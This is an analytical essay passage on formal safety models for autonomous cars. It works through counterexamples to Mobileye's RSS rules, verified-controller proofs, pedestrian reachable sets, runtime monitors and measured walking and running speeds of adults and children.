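Definition 22, the rule for roads without clear lanes, protects her better. It compares all the positions each party could reach while braking, including those the car could reach by changing its heading during the response time. The car's reachable positions therefore form a fan that widens with distance. At 50 km/h the fan is about 21 m long, so a heading change of just over a quarter of a degree uses up the spare 10 cm. If the designer allows for a change of one degree, a car that will pass 0.6 m from her may approach at no more than about 20 km/h.

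Intel publishes an open-source implementation of RSS. Its documentation warns that the software simplifies the calculation and may produce invalid results for some parameters. The software lets the user choose how much the car's rate of turn may change, so the RSS definitions let a designer choose a narrow or wide fan. A wider fan weakens the counterexample, because the pedestrian has to stand further away for the pass at 50 km/h to remain legal, which gives the car more time to brake. The table treats each possible change of heading as a straight line at that angle.

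| Change of heading allowed for | Clearance required at 50 km/h | Where she stands | Highest speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 m | 0.6 m | 42 km/h |
| 1° | 0.9 m | 1.0 m | 34 km/h |
| 2° | 1.2 m | 1.3 m | 28 km/h |
| 4° | 2.0 m | 2.0 m | 13 km/h |

At just under six degrees the counterexample disappears, because the pedestrian would have to start so far away that the car could stop before she reached its path. These angles are not extreme. At 50 km/h, turning by one degree in half a second means a sideways acceleration of about 0.5 m/s², which is a very gentle bend, and four degrees means about 2 m/s². If a designer allowed for everything the steering might do, little of the problem would remain. But a designer can reasonably argue that the car controls its own steering and will hold its line, in which case the counterexample still ends in a collision at 38 km/h.

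With no allowance for steering, Definition 22 is more lenient on the car than the calculation above. Just before the danger arises, the woman could brake and stay clear of the car even if it drove on, but the car could not be sure of staying clear of her by braking if she walked on. The definition then requires only her to brake and lets the car continue. Intel notes that its software can therefore return "Continue Forward" when the situation is dangerous. The surrounding text of the RSS paper asks cars to yield to pedestrians on residential streets, but Definition 22 itself does not mention priority. The figure of 38 km/h assumes that the car brakes anyway, as any real car surely would.

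### The duty to evade

The fifth RSS rule, to avoid a crash where possible, applies under Definition 13 when the other party has failed to respond properly and some legal manoeuvre would prevent the collision. The woman first fails to respond properly when she does not begin to stop, about 0.55 s after setting off. By then the car is 4.4 m from her, and it needs 12 m to stop even if its brakes act at once. The van rules out a swerve. (Without the van, steering might well save her, because she is only 19 cm inside the car's path at impact.)

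Definition 13 requires no manoeuvre here, since none would prevent the collision. It also does not require the car to brake only to hit the pedestrian more slowly. Manheim concedes that the duty to evade would be the hardest of the five rules to verify, but adds that the guarantee of not being at fault does not generally need it.

### Was the risk foreseeable and cheap to avoid?

People crossing the road in front of a car that is driving straight ahead are about as foreseeable as anything in traffic. Research for NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, lists this first among five priority situations for using radio communication to prevent crashes with pedestrians. Driving the last 30 m before the woman at 20 km/h instead of 50 takes only about three seconds longer.

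It is harder to say whether the risk was substantial. Drivers pass attentive adults at the roadside all day, and very few of those adults walk into the traffic. This woman is facing the road but looking at her phone. A careful driver would notice that, but the RSS formulas have no term for it. They would also give the same circle for a toddler unless the designer had set separate values for toddlers.

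The case does not disprove the RSS theorem, because the woman broke one of its assumptions, but it does refute the claim that a car must be driving carefully if it obeys RSS as the paper illustrates it. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) contains a related simulated encounter, in which the behaviour under test counts as proper at every step and a pedestrian still collides with the front corner of the car. That check used only a subset of the RSS rules, so it is weaker evidence about the full model, but it illustrates that following the rules does not guarantee a safe outcome.

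### A child at the kerb

On a road where cars have priority, a car may assume that people on the pavement will stay there, so none of the doubts about circles and steering arise. Suppose some children are playing with a ball on the pavement, and the kerb is 1 m from the path of a car doing 50 km/h. The ball rolls into the road when the car is 14 m away. A boy runs off the kerb after it, accelerating at 2 m/s², and reaches the car's path after one second. The car starts braking at 8 m/s² after 0.5 s and hits him at about 32 km/h. At 30 km/h it would have stopped more than 5 m short of him.

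The safe distance at 50 km/h is about 21 m with this braking, so the boy entered the road too late, and the car is not responsible under RSS. No rule requires the car to slow down beforehand, because priority does not depend on who is on the pavement. The car may therefore pass six children with a ball just as it may pass a man waiting for a bus. This is sensible near the man, but most people would call it reckless near the children. Slowing to 30 km/h for a hundred metres would add about five seconds to the journey.

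The duty to evade helps more here than it did for the woman, but only if the boy gives enough warning. Suppose he is instead running at 10 km/h across a wide lawn towards the same road, in plain view. By the formula he needs 5.2 m to stop, so the situation becomes dangerous when he is that far from the car's path. If the car is then 33 m from his path and both carry on, it will hit him at full speed. RSS requires him to start braking within half a second. If he doesn't, the car is still 26 m away and can stop in 12 m, or in 19 m if it needs another half second to react. A legal manoeuvre therefore exists, so Definition 13 requires the car to brake, and the boy is safe.

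The boy at the kerb starts from rest, so the situation becomes dangerous only 0.2 s after he moves, and he does not break the rules until half a second later. By then the car is about 4 m from him.

Of the counterexamples, this one has the firmest support in the wording, because the rule about pavements explicitly permits the driving. It refutes the idea that one priority label per road can replace a driver's attention to the people beside the road. It does not show that the assumption about pavements is unreasonable in general, since most people on most pavements stay there.

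### A child behind a parked car

A boy runs out at 10 km/h from behind a parked car whose side is 0.8 m from the path of an approaching car. The approaching car first detects him when it is 5 m away. By the earlier formula for hidden pedestrians, it can stop within that distance from a speed of at most about 21 km/h. If it is travelling at 30 km/h, it hits him at 27 km/h. Above 36 km/h, it covers the 5 m before its response time ends, so it hits him without braking.

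A compliant car that allows for the boy must keep to that limit along this stretch. Version 6 assumes that a hidden pedestrian will not cut in, so the limit no longer applies and the car may drive at 50 km/h.

A designer can use Definition 24 to restore the limit in two ways. The first is to allow for hidden pedestrians running out at 10 km/h on this street, which covers the hidden boy. The second is to declare that driving faster than 20 km/h beside these parked cars is unreasonable, since the definition also sets limits for the car, and a car must not cause an unreasonable situation. Either choice fixes the model in this case, but not for the woman with the phone or the boy at the kerb, because Definition 24 applies only to people the car cannot yet see.

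Mobileye's guide to crash scenarios compares average speeds, a test that version 6 dropped. By this test, the car is plainly to blame in the boy's case, since it was moving at 50 km/h and he was moving at 10. The guide also applies the test in its worked scenario of a car that meets a pedestrian on a straight road. If the test covers visible pedestrians too, the car that hit the woman is to blame, since it averaged 13 m/s and she averaged 0.9. But in the guide's red-light example, the car is not to blame at any speed, so the guide's tests are not entirely consistent.

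So the hidden child counts against one sentence in version 6 and any car whose designer relied on it, but not against RSS as a framework. The framework has a place for the missing speed limit, though someone else must set it. The limit is also a greater burden here than in the earlier cases. Driving all of a 300 m street at 21 km/h instead of 50 takes half a minute longer, and a city has many such streets. But if a ball has just rolled out from between the parked cars, slowing down for the next 20 m adds two seconds, and carrying on at 50 km/h would be hard to justify.

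### Fault and harm

Manheim accepted that a car could still hit pedestrians who ignore the traffic and suddenly change course in front of it, "but I think fault is pretty clear here". He cited the duty to yield on residential streets and the 50 cm ball in support. The ball does not support his point, since the car that hit the woman had stayed outside it until she moved, but his view of fault is consistent with the model. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018), which analyzes part of RSS with response delays, states its theorem as "Whoever follows the policy won't be held responsible for an accident." Even this takes some care to prove, because with delays the moment from which blame is assessed can differ between the two parties, and it is not obvious that every accident has such a moment.

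Hasuo describes how people might use such a theorem after a crash. They could treat a record showing that a car followed the mathematical rules as strong evidence that it behaved responsibly. That seems right for following distances on a motorway. But the car that passed six children at 50 km/h could have an equally perfect record, which would prove only that the road was of a type where cars have priority.

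More than one person can also be at fault for the same collision. A boy can be wrong to run into the road while the driver is wrong to be going so fast. Mobileye acknowledges that more than one party can be responsible under RSS, but only if each of them broke a rule, so the car can never be held responsible for a risk that no rule mentions. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), an analysis of a collision in which a driverless Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian, concludes that a car must still react reasonably to a mishap that somebody else started. It also warns against speeding up towards a person even when a prediction of what she will do looks reliable.

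*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) gives a moral argument for asking more of the car than of the pedestrian. It points out that people on foot bring much less danger into traffic because they are lighter and slower than cars, and that hardly anyone would die on the roads without motor vehicles. It concludes that drivers have a special responsibility to protect pedestrians. The planner it describes still gives less weight to risks that road users are themselves responsible for, for instance because they broke a traffic rule, so the boy's mistake would reduce the car's reason to slow down but not remove it.

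Manheim also argued that no human driver can get anywhere while being certain of never hitting someone who leaps out from behind an obstacle. He wrote that if safety meant that no harm could occur in any situation involving an AI system, only a "universal dictator" with control over every outcome would count as safe. In his view, people achieve safety through guarantees that each party follows rules that minimise foreseeable dangers.

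This is a good answer to anyone who demands zero collisions, but the counterexamples don't depend on that demand. At 20 km/h the car might still hit the woman. The complaint is that the car risked hitting her at 42 km/h when a three-second delay would have reduced the impact speed to 12 km/h. The rules therefore fail Manheim's own standard of minimising foreseeable dangers. He and Habryka may have disagreed less about how a car should drive than about whether RSS requires it to drive that way.

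Another participant doubted that anyone can define cause precisely enough for a proof. If a car slides on oil, the cause might be a saboteur or a lorry driver whose load tipped over. If it slides on ice, the cause might be the city's failure to salt the road earlier. A definition has to stop somewhere in this chain of causes. When the boy ran out from behind the parked car, his run, the parked car and the approaching car's speed all contributed to the collision. RSS stops at his run because its rules define that as the unreasonable part.

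### Safety "modulo assumptions"

In the same thread, the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich argued that to prove safety in an open world, a self-driving car would need a perfect measure of its own ignorance, which is impossible. The car has to predict pedestrians, dogs, toddlers and kangaroos, as well as people on kinds of personal transport that did not exist when its engineers designed it. Manheim agreed with the general claim but held that it does not affect the narrower task of designing a car that doesn't cause accidents.

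Dietterich then proposed the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" is a mathematician's word for "leaving aside". Researchers would state their assumptions and measure progress by how far they could reduce them. Manheim liked the idea and added the phrase to the title of his post.

We can use the example of the woman with the phone to calculate how much clearance the car needs under a weaker assumption. Suppose we no longer assume that she will stop, only that she accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² and has some top speed. If the car starts braking half a second after she moves and must stop before she can reach its path, the clearance it needs depends on its speed.

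| Car's speed | Clearance if she may walk at up to 1.4 m/s | Clearance if she may run at up to 10 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 1.2 m | 1.4 m |
| 30 km/h | 1.7 m | 2.4 m |
| 50 km/h | 2.6 m | 4.3 m |

With only 0.6 m of clearance, the car would have to pass the pedestrian at 8 km/h. Its safety proof would still not cover a sprinter or someone falling off a skateboard, but it would no longer depend on the pedestrian looking up from her phone. The car would also have to slow down for almost everyone it passed on a street too narrow to leave 4.3 m on either side.

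## Verified controllers and reachable sets

The woman with the phone was hit because the model assumed that she would stop. Some other formal methods drop that assumption and prove that the car stays safe even if a pedestrian moves in any direction at any moment, as long as she stays below a top speed. Such a proof would cover the woman with the phone, but it depends on choosing the right top speed and on detecting her in time. A car that allows for so many possible movements may also barely be able to drive down the street.

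### A safety case with four models

In *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022) show where a machine-checked proof could fit into a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Their requirement is "There are no impacts with pedestrians." Unlike the aim of RSS, this requirement does not depend on who caused the impact.

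They write a small formal model for each of the car's three components and one for its surroundings.

| Part | What the model assumes | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | If the situation is not safe, the car requests its hardest braking | A software fault |
| Surroundings | The car does not reverse, and the pedestrian's sideways speed is between 0 and 10 | A faster pedestrian |
| Sensing | If she is within range, the car places her at most ε further ahead than she is, and never behind it when she is in front | A van that hides her |
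| Brakes and motor | The actual acceleration exceeds the requested one by at most δ | Ice |

The assumptions limit errors only in the dangerous direction. The car may underestimate its distance to the pedestrian, or brake harder than requested, without violating any assumption.

The sensing model assumes that the car detects every pedestrian within range. A child hidden behind a parked van ten metres away violates this assumption even if the cameras work perfectly, so the theorem does not cover this case.

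Krook and colleagues assume that a proof exists, rather than presenting one, and show how the argument would use it. They also leave the test for "safe" abstract, suggesting that it could check whether an acceleration chosen now might make it impossible to stop for the pedestrian later. Their limit of 10 on pedestrian speed has no unit, so it could mean a jog (10 km/h) or a sprint (10 m/s). They acknowledge that they offer no evidence for this limit and that someone would have to validate it for the roads where the car will drive.

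### What happens when the speed limit changes

A simple test for "safe" shows how much depends on this number. Suppose a woman stands at a distance d to the side of the car's path and may set off at any moment, at any speed up to V. The car is already too close to stop short of her. It must therefore come to rest before she can reach its path. Stopping takes ρ + v/b seconds, so the car may pass only if

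d ≥ V(ρ + v/b).

The highest permitted speed is b(d/V − ρ). With a response time of 0.5 s and braking at 8 m/s², the formula gives these speeds:

| Assumed top speed of the pedestrian | 2 m from the path | 3 m from the path | 4 m from the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h | 27 km/h | 48 km/h | 69 km/h |
| 10 km/h | 6 km/h | 17 km/h | 27 km/h |
| 10 m/s | may not pass | may not pass | may not pass |

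At 3 m, doubling the assumed pedestrian speed from 5 to 10 km/h cuts the car's permitted speed to about a third. The other tolerances matter less. Allowing for a sensor error of half a metre lowers the permitted speed from 48 km/h to 37 km/h, and allowing instead for brakes 1 m/s² weaker than requested lowers it to 42 km/h.

Suppose the designer chose 5 km/h as the maximum pedestrian speed, and a man 3 m from the path runs towards it at 10 km/h when the car is 13 m away. He reaches the path in 1.08 s, after the car has been braking for 0.58 s, and it hits him at 31 km/h. Every step of the proof is still correct. Someone who read only the requirement and the certificate from the theorem prover would believe that the car does not hit pedestrians. They would have to read the model of the surroundings to learn that this holds only for people who walk.

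### Allowing for broken assumptions

Krook and colleagues allow for failed assumptions by limiting how often each may fail. They start from a table of tolerable collision rates. Impacts below 10 km/h may happen once in 100,000 hours of driving, and the interval grows tenfold with each further 10 km/h, up to a billion hours for impacts above 40 km/h. They also assume that on an urban road at 50 km/h, a pedestrian appears in front of the car once in 1,000 hours, so at most 1 per cent of these encounters may end in an impact below 10 km/h. They divide this 1 per cent among planning, sensing and braking. They give no share to the limit on the pedestrian's speed, so the calculation in effect assumes that pedestrians never exceed it.

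For impacts above 40 km/h, the same division gives one encounter in a million. The proof rules out an impact while its assumptions hold, but it does not show how severe an impact would be if one of them failed. Unless another argument limits the impact speed, the assumptions would therefore have to hold in all but one encounter in a million, which is a very demanding standard for any claim about how fast people move.

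The risk table comes from precautionary safety, which sets the car's speed by how often people appear and how well the car brakes. On an urban road at 70 km/h, Krook and colleagues assume that a pedestrian appears once in 10,000 hours. If a car driving at 60 km/h would hit 5 per cent of these people at between 10 and 20 km/h, that would happen once in 200,000 hours. The table allows one such impact in a million hours, so the car must drive more slowly. Unlike a priority label, this rule makes the car slow down on roads where people often step out. But it uses averages for a type of road, so the children with the ball would not affect the car's speed.

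### How a faulty controller can pass a proof

*On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022), by the same four researchers, examines how such proofs can mislead. It uses a logic for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. In each pass through the model's loop, the surroundings change, the ordinary driving software requests an acceleration, a safety controller approves or overrides it, and the car moves for a short time. Proving that the car is always safe requires an invariant, a statement that is true at the start, stays true after every pass, and implies the safety requirement. The program KeYmaera X checks the proof.

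In their example, the car must stop for an obstacle. They assume that the obstacle is never closer than the car's braking distance, which seems fair because no controller could stop for anything closer. But the safety controller is faulty because it checks only whether the car could pass the obstacle during the next step, without reserving room to brake afterwards.

If the paper's numbers are in metres and seconds, the car starts at rest 1 m from the obstacle. It can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and is assumed to brake at 3 m/s². One second of full acceleration would take it exactly 1 m, so the controller approves a request for 1.8 m/s². A second later the car has moved 0.9 m and is travelling at 1.8 m/s, so it needs 0.54 m to stop but has only 0.1 m left.

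A real car would hit the obstacle. But in the model, the next pass through the loop first chooses the obstacle's position again, and the assumption discards every position closer than 0.54 m, so the obstacle has to jump at least 44 cm ahead. KeYmaera X accepts the proof because the car stays behind the obstacle in every case that remains.

Their obstacle is supposed to be stationary, but the same mistake is easy to make with pedestrians. A designer might assume that nobody steps out within the car's stopping distance, again because no car could stop for someone who did. With the braking values used earlier, this excludes people who step out up to 4.7 m ahead of a car at 20 km/h, and up to 19 m ahead of one at 50 km/h. The model therefore restricts pedestrians more as the car drives faster, and a controller that speeds up beside a crowded pavement can still be proved safe. The RSS rule for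 pavements has a similar effect, though it is explicitly a rule about blame.

Selvaraj and colleagues propose also proving that, whenever the invariant holds, the assumptions still allow the obstacle to stay where it was. The original invariant, that the car has not passed the obstacle, does not meet this condition. A stronger invariant, that the car still has room to brake, does meet it, but the faulty controller does not preserve that invariant, so its proof fails. A corrected controller also reserves the distance the car will need to brake after accelerating. In the example, it would require 1.67 m and refuse the request. A comparable condition for pedestrians would be that the car's choice of speed must never remove a pedestrian's option of stepping out.

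A proof can also succeed because its assumptions are so strict that the safety controller has nothing to do. In a second example, the driving software never moves the car farther than its braking distance in one step, and the surroundings always leave that much room. The proof then succeeds no matter what the safety controller does. Selvaraj and colleagues suggest deleting the controller from the model and trying the proof again. If it still succeeds, it does not support any claim about the controller. A model in which everyone stays on the pavement would fail this test, because the car would never hit anyone even without the controller.

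In the extreme case, the assumptions contradict each other. One might require every pedestrian near the kerb to stand still, while another requires them all to move at 1 km/h or more. No behaviour satisfies both, so any claim about all permitted behaviours is vacuously true, including the claim that the car never hits anyone. Checking that the model has at least one safe run detects this contradiction, but it does not detect the milder problem of a controller with nothing to do, because such a model has plenty of safe runs.

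These tests look for faults inside a model. None of them would flag a limit of 5 km/h on a street where children run.

### Passive safety

Even a person walking into a parked car violates a requirement of no impacts. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) uses a weaker requirement called passive safety, which allows a collision with a moving obstacle only if the robot is stationary at the time. Formally, the robot's distance from every obstacle must be greater than zero whenever its speed is not zero.

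They prove this with an earlier version of KeYmaera X. The proof assumes very little about the obstacles, which may move in any direction at any speed up to V. Obstacles are not required to stop, and the proof does not consider who has priority. The woman with the phone would satisfy these assumptions if V were at least walking pace.

In the first version of the proof, a robot that is not accelerating must keep a distance of more than

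v²/(2b) + Vv/b + ρ(v + V)

from every obstacle. The first term and ρv are the robot's own stopping distance, and the rest is how far the obstacle could travel in the meantime. For a car at 50 km/h and pedestrians limited to 5 km/h, this comes to 22 m. The rule applies to people beside the car as well as to those ahead, so the car would have to slow to about 10 km/h to pass someone 3 m to its side.

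A refined version measures the obstacle's distance from the robot's path instead of from the robot. For a car at constant speed, the required clearance is then V(ρ + v/b), as in the example above, and the car may pass the same person at 48 km/h. Mitsch and colleagues make the same assumptions about the obstacle in both versions. The gain comes entirely from describing the car's path more precisely, so some of the excessive caution of formal methods does not come from assumptions about pedestrians.

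Mitsch and colleagues point out that passive safety still allows a robot to "go kamikaze" by stopping where others cannot avoid hitting it. This matters less for pedestrians than for cyclists, because walking into a stationary car rarely does much harm. But a car that stops a centimetre in front of a running child also satisfies passive safety.

They therefore prove a stronger property, passive friendly safety, under which the robot also leaves the obstacle enough room to stop. For a pedestrian running at 10 km/h, with the half-second response and 2 m/s² braking from the RSS examples, this adds 3.3 m to the first formula. This brings the pedestrian's response time and braking back into the model, but the theorem assumes only that she can stop within that distance, whether or not she does.

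Another variant, passive orientation safety, covers robots that cannot see all around them. The robot must be able to stop within the area it can see. If an obstacle from outside that area hits the robot, Mitsch and colleagues count the collision as the obstacle's fault. This is reasonable for a car approaching from behind, but applying it to a child who runs out from between parked vans would have much the same effect as the sentence about hidden pedestrians in version 6 of the RSS paper.

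Because V is a symbol in these proofs, a designer can give it any value without redoing them. Mitsch and colleagues suggest basing the value on measurements, for example by setting it two standard deviations above the mean speed. The guarantee then becomes probabilistic. If speeds were normally distributed, about one pedestrian in 44 would move faster than V.

### How to compute a pedestrian's reachable set

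A car can calculate as it drives where each pedestrian might go, instead of relying on one rule proved in advance for all situations. The simplest reachable set is a circle. Its radius starts at the error in the pedestrian's measured position and grows at the pedestrian's assumed top speed, V. With an error of half a metre and a top speed of 10 km/h, the radius is 3.3 m after one second and 8.8 m after three. The car computes its own future positions in the same way and checks for overlaps. If its planned path and the braking that would follow stay clear of every circle until the car has stopped, the plan is safe. If not, the car brakes or keeps to an earlier plan that passed the check.

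Full worst-case sets work poorly at low speed. As the car slows to a stop, the required clearance V(ρ + v/b) shrinks only to Vρ, which is 1.4 m for a pedestrian who might run at 10 km/h. A car with this model cannot start moving while someone stands within 1.4 m of its path, and on a narrow street with a busy pavement, someone nearly always does. Mitsch and colleagues also note that the permitted speed can drop to zero when obstacles are fast or the robot reacts slowly.

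Assuming a realistic limit on pedestrians' acceleration lets the car creep past people who are standing still, because a person who starts from rest at 2 m/s² covers only 25 cm in half a second. The assumption helps less with people who are already walking or running.

Mitsch and colleagues also prove that their robot can make progress, for instance by crossing an intersection after another vehicle has passed. This proof assumes a minimum speed for the other vehicle, rather than the maximum used in the safety proof, because the vehicle could otherwise stop in the middle and block the robot forever. The progress proof would not hold for a steady stream of people on a zebra crossing, even if each of them walked briskly.

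### Leaving out what pedestrians should not do

A designer can shrink a pedestrian's reachable set by removing the places where she has no right to be. If she faces a red light, the designer can remove the roadway, so that the set ends at the kerb and the car may pass her at any speed. This is the RSS assumption about pavements in geometric form. The resulting set includes only places she is allowed to go, and may be much smaller than the area she could physically reach.

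In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes*, Söderlund, Jiang and colleagues (2023) reduce the reachable sets by predicting what each pedestrian intends to do. They remark that the law normally limits people to places such as pavements and crossings, but they do not rely on this, and they include illegal crossing as one of their categories.

One method for predicting where a pedestrian might go starts from recorded trajectories at a large intersection with traffic lights in Tianjin, China. It divides them into short pieces, and a simple program labels each piece with a behaviour mode, such as crossing to the left, crossing straight ahead, crossing illegally or not crossing. For a new pedestrian, the method selects the pieces that have her mode, begin near her position and head within 45 degrees of her direction. It uses the velocities in these pieces to calculate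 a set of possible positions for up to nine seconds ahead.

The sets are much smaller than those of a baseline that ignores mode and heading. For a pedestrian at one corner of the intersection, the set for crossing to the right had about a fifth of the baseline's area, and the set for crossing straight ahead had about a tenth. A car whose route crosses the baseline's set but avoids the smaller one could keep driving instead of waiting.

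Using modes reduces accuracy. Söderlund and colleagues held back about 100 seconds of recordings and checked how often the pedestrian's true position lay inside the predicted set. For predictions more than three seconds ahead, the figure settled at around 91 per cent with modes and around 98 per cent for the baseline.

Their theorem guarantees that the set contains every position the pedestrian can reach, provided that the mode and labels are correct and the recordings cover the full range of velocities for that mode. If these conditions and the underlying model of motion had always held, the figure would have been 100 per cent, so the model or at least one of its assumptions failed in about 9 per cent of predictions. Most of these misses would not lead to a collision, but the rate is still far above the 1 per cent that Krook and colleagues allowed for failures of the whole car, and they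 allowed that only for slow impacts. Söderlund and colleagues expect better labelling to improve the figure significantly.

Two features of the experiment make the result less relevant to someone standing at the kerb. The researchers removed movement slower than 0.5 m/s, which excludes most people waiting beside a crossing. The labels for several modes also depend on where the person later went, which is information a car on the road does not have. The car would need a classifier that recognises the mode in advance, and the researchers leave building one to future work.

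### An online monitor on a real car

In *Online Monitoring for Safe Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2019) combine prediction with reachable sets on a small electric car. A camera locates the pedestrian to within half a metre. The software considers three possible intentions: crossing the car's path, or walking alongside it in either direction. It tracks 600 simulated guesses about her, initially 200 for each intention, and gives more weight to those that match her movements. Five times a second, it picks the most likely intention and predicts a single path to the corresponding goal.

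The monitor then calculates where the car might be over the next few seconds. Existing tools were built to run offline and can take minutes for a model of this kind, far too slow for driving. Du and colleagues learn beforehand how much small differences in the starting state can change the car's path. On the road, the monitor simulates a few paths and widens each by that amount. It also widens the pedestrian's predicted path to allow for measurement error. If the car's widened paths overlap with the pedestrian's, the car brakes.

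Looking three seconds ahead takes about 100 milliseconds of computation, and looking five seconds ahead takes 160. The three-second computation is fast enough to be useful, though it is at the upper end of the 10 to 100 milliseconds that Du and colleagues consider necessary.

The reported accuracies of between 92 and 99 per cent measure how often the car's actual position lay within its own reachable set. The pedestrian's reachable set has no comparable test. It is a band of constant width around one predicted path, so it allows for errors in measuring her position but not for a change of mind. If the band extends half a metre to each side and she turns towards the road at 1.4 m/s, she leaves it in less than 0.4 s.

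In tests in an indoor arena, the real car drove past a pedestrian who walked beside the lane and braked for one who was about to cross. Du and colleagues state that they tested only scenarios in which the software had predicted the pedestrian correctly. The experiment therefore shows that the calculation is fast enough and that the parts work together, but not what happens when a pedestrian steps into the lane after the software predicted they would walk along it.

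### Checking the assumptions while driving

Any of these assumptions can fail, so it makes sense for the car to watch for failures. Mitsch and colleagues do this with ModelPlex, which derives a monitor from the verified model by an automatic proof. The monitor checks whether the model allows the change from each set of measurements to the next. If an obstacle has moved faster than V, or the robot has chosen an acceleration that the model forbids, the monitor triggers a fail-safe action such as stopping.

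Monitoring works well when an assumption fails long before it matters. Suppose the car is driving at 48 km/h on the assumption that nobody exceeds 5 km/h, and the monitor detects a jogger at 10 km/h on the pavement 30 m ahead, 3 m from the car's path. The car should pass him at no more than 17 km/h. With comfortable braking at 4 m/s², it needs 26 m to slow to that speed, including the distance it travels during its response time, so the warning comes early enough.

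The monitor helps much less with the man who suddenly runs towards the road from 3 m away. As soon as he moves closer, he is within the required clearance and the car has to brake anyway, so a warning that triggers braking adds nothing. If each measurement of his position can be wrong by half a metre, the monitor also needs 0.7 s to rule out walking, and by then he is a metre from the car's path. The car would have had to slow down before he moved, when every assumption still held.

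Selvaraj and colleagues make the same criticism of monitors, using their faulty controller as an example. The monitor would detect the problem when the obstacle failed to jump ahead as the model requires. By then the car is 10 cm from the obstacle and moving at 1.8 m/s, so stopping would require braking at about 16 m/s², twice the deceleration of a hard emergency stop. In their example with overly strict assumptions, they expect that the monitor might instead brake unnecessarily, because a departure from the model need not be dangerous.

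The assumption that people stay on the pavement is especially hard to monitor, because it holds until the moment someone steps off. Krook and colleagues describe the same difficulty in testing. A car that passes a pedestrian with no chance to brake has already made a mistake, but the mistake shows only if she enters the road. A useful monitor would have to react to earlier signs, such as a ball rolling towards the kerb or a child who has started to run. Du and colleagues' estimate of intentions is a step towards this, but it can be wrong, and the car would still need enough room to stop when it is.

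## Measurements of how pedestrians move

A monitor often detects a broken assumption too late, so a designer must choose realistic limits before the car sets off. *Literature Review on Kinematic Properties of Road Users* (2022) surveys the standards, regulations and research that could be the basis for such limits. The engineering association IEEE published it to support its own standard on assumptions in safety models. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) applied the standard's method to driving scenarios and described other road users' behaviour as kinematic bounds (limits on quantities such as speed and acceleration).

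### Walking and running speeds

*Prediction Horizon Requirements for Automated Driving* (2024) models walking speed as a normal distribution with a mean of 1.34 m/s (4.8 km/h) and a standard deviation of 0.37 m/s. Under this model, about 45 per cent of people walk faster than 5 km/h. A proof that assumes pedestrians move no faster than 5 km/h, like the one in the earlier examples, would not cover these walkers or people who run.

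People also walk faster when they cross the road. *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020) cites field measurements of 1.48 m/s on pavements and 1.58 m/s on the road. Its own participants, who met automated cars in a virtual street, walked at 1.52 and 1.68 m/s respectively. Speed varies even more with the purpose of the walk. Bentley Systems' *LEGION entity speeds sizes and luggage sizes* (2021), a table for users of its crowd-simulation software, gives a mean preferred speed of 1.10 m/s for tourists and 3.08 m/s for runners, though the company keeps its detailed speed profiles confidential.

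*Free Speed Distributions for Pedestrian Traffic* points out that, in all such figures, an observer cannot tell whether a walker is moving at the speed she would choose or whether other people are holding her up. Speeds recorded on a crowded pavement may therefore be lower than the same people would reach on an empty one.

The most useful recent measurements of children come from *How Long Does It Take to Stop?* (Tomasch, Hoschopf and colleagues, 2025), a study led from TU Graz in Austria. The researchers tested 93 primary school children aged six to ten, away from traffic. Each child walked twice, ran twice and sprinted once along a short track, and light beams timed them over four metres.

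| Age | Running: mean (standard deviation) | Sprinting: mean (standard deviation) | Fastest sprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.6 (1.7) km/h | 11.9 (1.4) km/h | 14.0 km/h |
| 7 | 10.4 (2.2) km/h | 12.9 (1.1) km/h | 14.5 km/h |
| 8 | 10.0 (1.7) km/h | 13.3 (1.0) km/h | 15.7 km/h |
| 9–10 | 11.4 (1.8) km/h | 13.6 (0.7) km/h | 14.8 km/h |

In Mobileye's example, a child runs out from behind a parked car at 10 km/h. The children timed by Tomasch and colleagues ran at roughly that speed when asked to run as they normally would on a road, and every child aged seven or older sprinted faster. Their true top speeds are probably higher still, because runners were still accelerating as they passed through the timed stretch.

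If a car relies on an assumed top speed for pedestrians, that assumption limits how fast it may pass them. A car that allows for 13.6 km/h, the average sprint of the oldest group, instead of 10 km/h may pass a child standing 3 m from its path at only about 8 km/h instead of 17.

### Setting off from the kerb

RSS's examples assume that a pedestrian accelerates at no more than 2 m/s². Researchers have measured pedestrians' acceleration less often than their steady speed. Vaughan and Bain, in *Speeds and accelerations of school children*, say that acceleration is often overlooked and warn that ignoring it can cause substantial errors, for instance in calculating how long a child took to run from the kerb to the point of collision. *Acceleration and Speeds of Young Pedestrians* (2000) reports accelerations from a standing start for people aged 5 to 17. It explains that these matter most when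 a child standing in full view of the driver runs into the road, because they determine how much time the driver had.

The Graz sprint times are enough to test the limit of 2 m/s². The children started from rest, and the timed stretch ran from 1.3 m to 5.3 m beyond the starting point. At a constant acceleration a, covering a distance x from rest takes √(2x/a) seconds, so the timed stretch takes

(√10.6 − √2.6)/√a ≈ 1.64/√a seconds.

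A child who averaged 13.6 km/h over those four metres took 1.06 s, which gives an acceleration of 2.4 m/s². This is a lower bound on the child's peak acceleration, because a child who stayed below 2.4 m/s² could not have covered the stretch that quickly. The same calculation gives 1.8 m/s² for the average six-year-old and 2.2 m/s² for the average seven-year-old. An error of 30 cm in a child's starting position would put the value for the oldest group between 2.2 and 2.7 m/s².

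So an average child aged seven or older violates the assumption when sprinting from a standstill. Raising the acceleration to 2.4 m/s², with everything else unchanged, moderately enlarges the circle around a standing pedestrian, from 50 cm to 66 cm. In the example of the woman with the phone, the larger circle would forbid the pass, because the car's path ran 60 cm from her.

### Stopping

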